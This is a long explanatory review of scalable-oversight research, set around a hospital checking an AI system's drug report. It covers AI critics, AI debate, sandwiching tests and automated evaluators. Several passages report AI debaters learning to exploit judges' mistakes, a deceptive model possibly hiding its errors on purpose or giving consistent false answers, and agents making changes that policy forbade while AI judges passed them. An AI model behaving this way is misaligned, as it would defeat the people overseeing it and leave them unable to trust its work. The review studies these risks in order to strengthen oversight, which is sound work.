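Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improved performance more than the AI did, and that teams relied on the AI less than individuals did. This suggests that colleagues can partly protect each other against automation bias. But a team of four might outperform one person just by voting. The study also had only six teams, which is too few to show whether it is better to talk before or after seeing the AI's answer. The tasks were logic puzzles, which favour discussion because one student can demonstrate the answer to another.

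Neither experiment had specialists from different fields check a long answer, so the case for discussion in the hospital still rests mostly on the older research.

### When to discuss, and what to record first

The hospital should have reviewers discuss a claim when one may have a fact or a demonstration that the others lack. When they all have the same evidence but weigh it differently, the hospital should collect their verdicts separately and then combine them.

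| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have read different sources | Exchange written lists of facts, then meet |
| Someone says they can show an error | Meet, and have them show it |
| Experts give different estimates for reasons the others haven't heard | Use the Delphi method |
| Experts know one another's reasons and still differ | Pool their estimates without another meeting |
| Everyone agrees before talking | Look for a doubter or for outcome data |

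In every case, each reviewer should first privately record a verdict, their confidence and the facts they relied on. The hospital needs these records to tell which row of the table applies, and it can't recover independent verdicts after the reviewers have discussed the answer.

Independent verdicts can be more useful than verdicts revised after hearing another opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two methods of combining human and AI judgement across 10 datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In the first, people saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. In the second, a person and the AI judged separately, and another person, judging independently, settled any disagreement. The second method was more accurate because people seldom gave up their own answer when correct advice contradicted it, while the independent tiebreakers tended to reach the same answer as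 the AI when it was right. So if the pharmacologist and the AI system disagree about a yes-or-no claim, the hospital could ask another pharmacologist, who has seen neither answer, before calling a meeting.

Recording a verdict first does not ensure a good discussion. The students in Stasser and Titus's study wrote down their preferences privately, and most groups whose members held different facts still chose the wrong candidate. Committing to a verdict might even strengthen the confirmation bias that Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found. Reviewers can reduce that risk by keeping their verdicts private until they have gone through the facts.

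An objection that a reviewer raised privately should stay open until someone answers it with evidence, even if that reviewer gives way in the meeting. If the pharmacologist drops an objection in their second written verdict and can give no reason except that the statistician seemed sure, the hospital should go by the first verdict.

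## Use AI critics and AI debate to help reviewers find errors

Reviewers can't discuss an error that none of them has noticed, but they may recognise it once somebody points it out. The lawyer would probably never spot the faulty kidney adjustment alone. But suppose a second AI system reports that page 9 adjusts for kidney function at six months, and that a table on page 20 shows the drug damaging patients' kidneys. The lawyer can check both pages in minutes. They would still need the statistician to explain why it matters, but the statistician would have two pages to read instead of forty.

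AI systems can point out flaws in two main ways. In critique, a model lists possible flaws and a person checks them:

1. The hospital gives the report to an AI critic and asks what is wrong with it.
2. The critic lists possible flaws, with a page number and a reason for each.
3. A reviewer checks each flaw against the report and its sources, and discards any that are not real.
4. The reviewer decides whether the remaining flaws change the recommendation.

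In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue and a person decides between them:

1. The hospital asks a question with two possible answers, such as "Do the trial results apply to patients aged 79?"
2. One model argues for yes and the other for no. They are usually two copies of the same model.
3. Each model reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
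4. A reviewer reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

Debate relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If the model arguing for "yes" cites a paper that does not cover age, its opponent has an incentive to point this out.

### Debate with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate corrects people's mistakes. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical developments such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants had no expertise in the subject and agreed not to look anything up.

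Another group took part in consultancy, in which a single copy of the model argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions. The researchers assigned the statement, which was sometimes the false one. The numbers of people in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41%) | 41 (51%) |
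| Right after | 53 (58%) | 39 (49%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

Debate changed the minds of about a third of the people who were wrong, but only a tenth of those who were right. Consultancy changed people's minds about equally often in both directions. It also raised their average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

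The two groups' final scores differ by about nine percentage points, which could be due to chance in groups this small. The debate group also started unusually low, so it had more room to improve. People who began with a false belief about the general topic were still right only 44% of the time after the debate. And the researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists verify them.

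People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. In a larger sample, which included people who went on to discuss the debate they had read, 61% of verdicts were right. This rose to 75% for verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85, but only 28% of all verdicts met that threshold. Combining three people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave the right answer 65% of the time, but discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

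The hospital should not assume that an AI judge could replace the reviewer. Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

An earlier experiment found a similar advantage for debate on subjects people have strong opinions about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They could question copies of GPT-4o, which argued with the help of reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% over 448 debates and fell from 61%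 to 60% over 448 consultancies. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56% under consultancy. Among sceptics, accuracy rose with both methods, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

The first successful human experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about a long story, quoting short passages to a judge who had not read it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the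 human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

Debate looks especially useful when only the debaters can see the text, because their quotations are then the judge's only evidence. The hospital's reviewers can open every source but lack the training to interpret them. Carro and colleagues note that debate has given mixed results when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Their experiment is closer to the hospital's situation than the earlier ones, because its debaters had no secret text. However, its questions needed only a fact or two, not a long chain of reasoning.

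### When the AI chooses its own answer

In all of these consultancies, the researchers told the AI which answer to defend, so it defended the wrong answer about half the time. The hospital's AI system chose its own recommendation and is presumably right more often than that. Open consultancy is therefore the fairer comparison for the hospital.

Recchia and colleagues, whose AI research guidance did not help reviewers, wrote that they knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model (one of the most capable available). The experiments by Rahman and Carro are not counterexamples, because the researchers assigned the consultant a side instead of letting it choose.

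In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer, but only 37% of the time when it defended the wrong one. If the consultant's answer is the one under review, the catch rate is 37% and the false alarm rate is 16%. Participants in debates were right 70% of the time. If they did equally well whichever answer was right, their catch rate would be 70% and their false alarm rate 30%.

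Now suppose the AI chooses its own answers and gets 90 of 100 questions right. At the same two rates, people would get about 79 right after a consultancy and 70 after a debate. Debate would catch 7 of the AI's 10 errors instead of about 4, but it would also raise about 27 false alarms instead of 14. The two methods would be equally accurate if the AI were right about 70% of the time. Above that, debate would be less accurate overall but would still catch more errors.

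This calculation assumes that people would respond to the consultant the same way if they knew it was usually right. They would probably defer to it more, so they would raise fewer false alarms and catch fewer errors.

In their preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues compared debate with something close to open consultancy. They had 192 people answer difficult questions while chatting freely with an older model, GPT-3.5. Half also read short arguments the model had written for each of the two possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time.

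Even a team that beats both the person and the model may not be finding the model's errors. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about general knowledge and found that people did best when they had not consulted the model at all. Those who ended up with the right answer also sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who ended up wrong (5.6). People may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. The pharmacologist could do the same with the hospital's report, and the team would look successful even though nobody had checked the statistics.

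### Critics that find flaws and invent them

Models are often better at criticising an answer than at producing one. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) tested eight models, with the much stronger GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its verdicts on answers. Across the eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while GPT-5.4's agreement with their critiques stayed between 88% and 96%. No person checked the critiques, so the result doesn't show that people can judge them. If GPT-5.4 shares a bias with the weaker models, the agreement rates wouldn't reveal it.

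Two papers report the best-known human experiments on AI critics. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to criticise summaries. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time.

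But both kinds of critic sometimes invented problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone and caught about as many real ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) counts the failure to catch more real problems as a limit on what the people added.

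An invented flaw wastes time and could also do harm. If the critic wrongly claims that the trials used 50 mg, a reviewer might "correct" a dose that was right. The hospital can require the critic to give an exact quotation for every flaw. Anyone could then easily check a claim that page 12 gives the wrong dose by comparing the page with the trial paper. Quotations help less when the critic claims that the statistical method is unsound, because only a statistician can judge that objection.

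A critic's silence is also weak evidence that a page is sound, because AI systems tend to make the same errors.

### Help that shows evidence instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind has studied how to present AI help so that people neither trust it too much nor ignore it. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described rater assistance, in which an AI assistant researches a claim and reports to the person rating it. Raters trust the assistant too much if its mistakes make them less accurate than they would have been alone, and too little if they stay wrong when it is right.

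Jain and colleagues later published the results. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and had people and an AI fact-checker judge whether each was accurate. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

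The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority of the raters and 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority of raters. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest. This method, which they call hybridisation, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

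They then tested nine ways of helping raters with the uncertain sentences, using about 70 people for each. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 sentences, split by whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

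Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, they followed the verdicts, right or wrong. Showing raters two sets of reasoning for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate, made no clear difference, and raters may have ignored both sets.

With search results and quotations, a majority of raters was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, and the combined accuracy over all 1,918 rose to 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because the unassisted ratings used for comparison came from an earlier round and many raters took part in more than one. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that the combined accuracy reached 90.3%. In that round, showing quotations made no significant difference, and showing the reasoning, verdicts and confidence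 reduced accuracy.

This result comes closest to being a counterexample to Recchia and colleagues' remark about open consultancy. On the uncertain sentences, raters who saw quotations were more accurate than those who saw only the fact-checker's verdict and confidence. But the second group did not see an argument for the verdict, which people in open consultancy do, and the researchers had chosen sentences on which the fact-checker was often wrong. The remark therefore still seems to hold, although a test that included open consultancy would not be hard to run.

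The hospital could divide its work in a similar way, by running the AI system many times and sending specialists the claims on which the runs disagree. This would still miss many errors. The published accuracies imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that went to people. The rest, more than half, were in sentences that nobody checked because the fact-checker was confident. The hospital should therefore send its specialists some of the confident claims too.

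### AI raters built from expert judgement

Specialists could check far more claims if an AI rater could apply their standards for them. In October 2026 the company Forum AI described a way of building such raters. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, set out four steps:

1. Interview senior experts about real AI answers, asking for their reasons as well as their verdicts.
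2. Turn the reasons that recur into written standards, with examples.
3. Have other experts apply the standards separately to a set of answers, and settle their disagreements.
4. Adjust an AI rater until it reproduces the experts' verdicts, then test it on answers kept aside for this purpose.

They tried this on AI answers about the news. One rater sorted each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and also marked outlets controlled by a state. Another judged whether an answer was politically neutral. Goldfarb and colleagues scored the raters by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are deserved, P, with the catch rate, R:

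F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The raters scored 0.81 on the type of source, 0.97 on state control and 0.86 on neutrality, using roughly 150 items for each.

To see whether the experts' standards mattered, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents to devise their own standards for judging sources. The rater with the experts' standards had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on which sources were bad, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. But the agents had never seen the experts' labels and could only guess what the experts would count as bad. Even the expert-based rater had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts when ranking whole answers by the quality of their sources.

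Forum AI builds these raters, so an independent test would be more convincing. The company has also not yet validated its rater for factual accuracy, which the hospital would need most. A rater that copies experts perfectly will also copy the biases they share.

### Arguments too long for anyone to check

Debate can fail even when the honest debater knows that the other's conclusion is false. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find, so the honest debater cannot show the judge which step fails. The judge cannot distinguish this from a debate in which the long argument is sound and the opponent wrongly claims that it contains an error.

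For example, suppose that an AI debater argues in 100 steps that the drug is safe at 79, and that each step independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The opponent can therefore reasonably believe that the argument as a whole fails, even though each step is probably right. But if the rules require the opponent to name the faulty step, it can only guess.

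Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their method gives the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each smaller claim.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim in the same way, until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

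The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because it can assign a 99% probability to each of the 100 steps. The prover can beat it only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, the long argument gives it no advantage.

Under certain conditions, the method comes with a mathematical guarantee that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. One condition is that a true claim must have a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The 100-step argument is not stable. If each step were 99.9% likely to be right instead of 99%, the chance that all were right would rise from 37% to 90%, and few people could tell 99% from 99.9%. A debater defending a true conclusion that has only unstable arguments could still lose. The guarantee is also theoretical, so it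 does not show how well people judge such debates.

### Let the opposing debater overturn some human answers

Every form of debate eventually depends on a person's answer to some question. If people consistently answer certain questions wrongly, a debater can win by steering the debate towards those questions. Carro and colleagues cite recent research in which training debaters to persuade a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

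In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial remedy on behalf of UK AISI. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over a claim, with Alice arguing that it is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and change people's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice would win exactly when she had an argument that held up under any changes Bob was allowed to make.

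Suppose ε is 5% and Alice argues that the heart failure drug prolongs life. Her argument relies on the blood marker, and questions about such markers make up 3% of all those people might have to answer. Bob overturns those answers, so her argument fails. Alice now needs another argument, perhaps from a trial that counted deaths. If that argument depends on a separate 3% of questions, Bob can't overturn both sets, because together they exceed his 5%. The rule therefore favours conclusions with several independent lines of support, even if nobody knows that the belief about the marker is false.

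Bob has to commit in advance to which answers he will overturn, or he could overturn whichever ones hurt him. A complete list of questions would be too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question arises, the organisers ask Cliff whether to overturn the answer, then reset him to his saved state so that his decisions stay consistent. They can also ask Cliff a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't overturn more than the permitted fraction.

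The result depends on which questions count towards the fraction. People might be wrong on only 2% of the medical questions they normally face, but skilled debaters could steer a debate towards that 2% until people were wrong about nearly every question in it. Irving could instead count only the questions that trained debaters ask. Researchers can observe those questions, but they may be strange, and people might be wrong about far more than ε of them.

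Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI alignment, objected that nobody can check the fraction by experiment. To measure how often people are wrong, researchers need to know the right answers, and they don't know them for many important questions.

Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time. If they do this for a sample of the right kind of questions, they can estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. This helps with slips and knowledge gap errors, but not with shared biases. He also suggested raising ε until the method stops producing useful work, then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing", since it bases ε on what keeps the method useful and not on how often people are wrong.

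Another objection in the same discussion is that Bob may be too powerful. Questions about one drug are a tiny fraction of all medical questions, so if Bob knows which drug the debate is about, he could overturn every answer about it, and Alice would lose even if the drug worked. Counting only questions about heart failure drugs would limit Bob more, but people might get a larger share of those questions wrong.

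The hospital could use the basic idea without trained debaters. A sceptical reviewer or an AI critic could strike out any one assumption in the report, even one that all four reviewers believe. If the recommendation no longer follows without the assumption about the blood marker, that assumption needs independent evidence before the hospital buys the drug.

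## Test the procedure on answers already known

The hospital cannot tell from the heart failure report whether its checking procedure works, because nobody knows which of the report's claims are wrong. It can first try the procedure on other questions whose correct answers are already known.

The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of this kind in 2021. She called it sandwiching, because the AI system knows more about the task than a group of non-experts and less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the system without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end.

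Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3, a language model of the time, had learned from far more medical research than any doctor could read, but also from outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The test would be whether people with no medical training could get it to give only good advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. They would be as unsure of their results as the hospital's reviewers are, but a doctor could judge those results afterwards.

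### Set up a sandwiching test

The hospital could run such a test with its own staff, since each reviewer is an expert in one field and a layperson in the other three:

1. The statistician collects 60 statistical claims from old AI reports and works out with a colleague which of them are wrong.
2. The pharmacologist, the economist and the lawyer judge half of the claims with the new method, such as an AI critic, and the other half without it. They may not ask the statistician.
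3. When they are satisfied with their verdicts, the statistician marks them.
4. The hospital changes the method where it failed and tries again with new claims.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as a method that non-experts can use correctly at the first attempt, with no experts to correct them. The hospital should therefore take its final score from claims it did not use to improve the method.

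Designing the test involves four choices, starting with the task. Questions with two possible answers are easy to mark, but they don't resemble a forty-page report. Claims from old reports are more like one, but someone has to establish which claims are correct.

The reviewers in the test should know about as much as the people who will do the real work. If the lawyer has a statistics degree, their score is weak evidence of how well other lawyers would do.

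The share of wrong answers is harder to choose. If 5 of 100 claims are wrong and reviewers catch about half of them, the catch rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the estimate is nearly useless. With 50 wrong claims, the standard error is 7 points. But reviewers who see that many errors will become suspicious, and Recchia and colleagues point out that such a test misses the danger that people defer to a system because they know it is usually right.

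Finally, the hospital needs to compare the method with reviewers working without it and with the AI system working without reviewers. Many studies include only the first comparison.

### People with a chatbot in 2022

Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified version of the test. They used multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys, so they needed no experts. Participants could talk to the AI model, a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from Anthropic, but could not retrain it.

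One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many school, university and professional subjects. The other, QuALITY, asked about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, not long enough to read the story, but the model had the full text. For each set, five people answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

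| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did about ten percentage points better than the model at its best. Bowman and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers could usefully study oversight with existing models, but warned against relying on plain conversation to supervise stronger ones. Participants sometimes accepted confident false claims. On the 84 MMLU questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

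Participants learned the right answer after every question, which nobody could tell them in real use, and this probably helped them work out which ways of questioning the model succeeded. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best unaided participant on each test, who scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY respectively. They knew or read too much to count as non-experts, but leaving them out made the experiment less likely to show cases where the model's help was useless.

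### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts. But the reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggests that on MMLU they may have just answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Each additional message a participant sent was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer. Participants who restarted the conversation at least once, as they might to cross-examine the model, were also right less often. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

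The link between long conversations and wrong answers does not prove that people used that strategy, since hard questions could cause both. There was no such link on QuALITY, where the strategy would have been useless because nobody could know the stories in advance. Participants reported checking the model's answers by asking it for quotations and finding them in the text.

An invented example shows why the strategy works with a weak model and fails with a strong one. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions. A weak model gets 60 right, 18 of them among the reviewer's 30 and 42 among the other 70. The reviewer corrects the model's 12 errors among the 30 without examining its arguments, so together they get 30 + 42 = 72 right, more than either would alone.

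Now suppose a stronger model gets 95 right, including all 30 that the reviewer knows. The team also gets 95 right, because the reviewer doesn't know the answers to the five questions the model got wrong and so catches none of the errors. If the reviewer is mistaken about 3 of the 30, the team gets only 92 right. The reviewer can improve on the model's answers only by knowing things the model doesn't, and this happens less often as models improve.

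### A test with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues designed their preliminary experiment to make that strategy useless. In it, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered four questions each. Before talking to the model, they were right 55% of the time, so they had little knowledge to rely on. They spent about seven minutes on each question and could not search the web.

After the conversations, they were right 71% of the time on average, 16 percentage points more than people working alone. They would have done better by copying the model's answer, which was right 75% of the time. This shortfall was statistically significant for people who only chatted with the model, but not for those who first read its arguments for both answers.

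The results also give the two error rates, if an answer that differs from the model's counts as a flag. Each participant had exactly one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a catch rate of 38%. The overall score then implies that participants disagreed with about 18% of the model's correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had given the right answer after getting it wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In another 12, participants had apparently entered the opposite of what they meant, learned nothing useful, already known the answer or looked it up against the rules. In the remaining 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. So participants overcame about a fifth of the model's 192 errors through their own reasoning.

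Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong and did not hurt them as much when it was right, but this analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because the others trusted the model more and it was usually right.

### Beat the simplest rules

A method should therefore do better than accepting whatever the AI system says. For questions with two possible answers, it is possible to work out when it will. Let A be the system's accuracy, c the reviewers' catch rate and f their false alarm rate. Reviewers end up right when they accept a correct answer or reject a wrong one, so their accuracy is

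A(1 − f) + (1 − A)c

This is greater than A only if

c/f > A/(1 − A)

When the system is right 75% of the time, the catch rate must be more than three times the false alarm rate. In the preliminary experiment, it was about twice the false alarm rate. When the system is right 95% of the time, the catch rate must be more than 19 times as high, and at 99%, more than 99 times.

The reviewer of 100 reports in the opening example has a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a ratio of 7.5. This ratio was high enough to improve on a system that was right 80% of the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer would lower accuracy to 89%.

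The hospital may still be right to keep the reviewer, because accuracy gives a missed error and a false alarm equal weight. The table shows how much work each rule creates per 100 answers, of which 95 are correct. A false alarm adds one unit of work, and a missed error adds either 10 or 100. These figures apply if the hospital corrects every error that somebody flags.

| Rule | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost if a missed error costs 10 | Cost if a missed error costs 100 |
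|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 5 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Act on the reviewer's flags | 1.25 | 9.5 | 22 | 134.5 |
| Recheck every answer | 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The reviewer is worth having in the first case, but in the second the hospital would do better to recheck everything. A sandwiching test should therefore compare a method with the two rules that require no judgement, accepting everything and flagging everything, using costs that match the real decision.

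Automated evaluators can fail this comparison too. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), four automatic evaluators scored 2,160 conversations in which AI agents (systems that take actions with software tools) handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. The first evaluator compared the final state of the customer database with an answer key. The second was an AI judge that read the conversation, and the third was the same judge, also given the company's policy document. The fourth was a simple rule that checked only whether the agent had changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise.

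Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, and Im weighted these to represent the whole set. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the human labels.

| Evaluator | Was the request handled correctly? | Did the agent follow policy? | Was it right to change the database, or not to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |
| AI judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| AI judge with policy document | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
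| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Answer key | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |

On policy, none of the four did better than passing everything, the baseline in the table's first row. Without that baseline, 67% might sound respectable. The AI judge gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it saw a conversation twice, so its consistency did not indicate accuracy.

The human labels on policy are not very reliable, however. The two labellers, one of whom was Im, agreed on only 65% of the conversations at first and 74% after clarifying their criteria, and they settled the rest by discussion. The differences in that column are also small enough that they could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer on one serious kind of error, in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that couldn't be cancelled under the policy. This happened in 11 of the labelled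 conversations, and the AI judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy document.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes when it did not have the document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the two people had found entirely correct. Someone who checked only the 11 forbidden changes would have missed these false alarms and thought the problem solved.

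### Did the reviewer find the real flaw?

A good catch rate can mislead if reviewers reject wrong answers for bad reasons. Suppose the lawyer flags the page with the faulty kidney adjustment because it cites too few papers. A test that records only verdicts would count this as a success. But the lawyer would also flag sound pages with few citations and pass the same error on a page with many.

To grade reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts, someone has to know exactly what is wrong with each answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five sets of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with some questions on law and surgery. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or described its errors. In some sets they also identified the first wrong step, and in one they judged every sentence.

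They then gave AI models two tasks. The first was to say whether a solution was correct or flawed. The second was to find and describe the flaw in a flawed solution. Another AI model compared this description with the expert's.

The first task also uses the F1 score, but here it measures passes instead of flags. It combines the share of passed solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are passed. Somebody who passed everything would therefore score well above zero. The second column gives that score, calculated from the published numbers of correct and flawed items. A dash means there was no human result or the task did not apply.

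| Items judged | F1: pass everything | F1: human experts | F1: best model | Real flaw found: human experts | Real flaw found: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 34% | 80% |
| Science solutions | 0.67 | – | 0.80 | – | 69% |
| Mathematical solutions | 0.67 | – | 0.87 | – | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 60% | 77% |
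| The same, right verdict for a wrong reason | – | – | – | 26% | 40% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |

GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the flaw. A hospital that chose an AI critic only for how well it tells correct answers from flawed ones might choose one that sends reviewers to the wrong part of the answer.

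The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but gave a wrong reason for it. The best model found the real problem in 40% of them, and experts found it in 26%. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when the final answer is wrong. In the hospital's report, a sound recommendation might rest partly on the faulty kidney adjustment, and the same adjustment might lead to a bad recommendation in the next report.

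Experts could score higher than the human figures reported here. The medical figures come from a single clinician, whereas several clinicians helped establish the right answers. Experts also disagreed about exactly what was wrong with some programs, so a low score may partly reflect different descriptions of the same fault. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

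Nobody in these tests used an oversight method, but the collection could be used to test one. The hospital could give the same flawed solutions to reviewers with and without an AI critic and count how many in each group name the real flaw.

### From known answers to unknown ones

A method that succeeds on known answers may still fail on the report if the report contains different kinds of errors. Experts or AI models deliberately introduced many of the flaws in the FindTheFlaws collection, and Recchia and colleagues warn that a deceptive model, or one trained to win debates, might make different ones. A lawyer who learns to spot inserted errors may be no better at spotting a persuasive error that the model's training failed to remove.

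The AI system in use may also differ from the one tested. Many of the successful participants in the preliminary experiment caught GPT-3.5 in a contradiction. A more capable model might give false answers that are consistent with each other, or hide its errors on purpose, leaving no contradiction to find. The hospital can look for early signs of this by repeating its test with harder questions and several models of increasing ability. If an AI critic improves on deference by 8 percentage points with a weak model, 4 with a better one and none with the best, the hospital shouldn't expect it to help with next year's model.

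UK AISI asks researchers for test problems that resemble future ones and that larger models solve no better than smaller ones, or even worse. Such problems would remain useful as models improve. It also wants a benchmark for judging research advice, and evidence that scores on it don't simply rise with general progress in AI.

A third difficulty is that sandwiching treats the experts' answer key as correct, so it cannot reveal a bias the experts share and would favour methods that reproduce their mistakes. If the hospital's experts wrongly believe that a fall in the blood marker predicts survival, a reviewer who accepts the claim scores a point, and one who doubts it is recorded as raising a false alarm.

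The hospital could avoid this by taking its answers from finished research that the AI system has not seen:

1. Find trials that finished recently and whose results appeared after the system's training data ends, or have not yet appeared.
2. Give the system only the evidence available before each trial, without web access, and ask it to predict the result and explain why.
3. Have reviewers who don't know the result check the prediction with the method under test.
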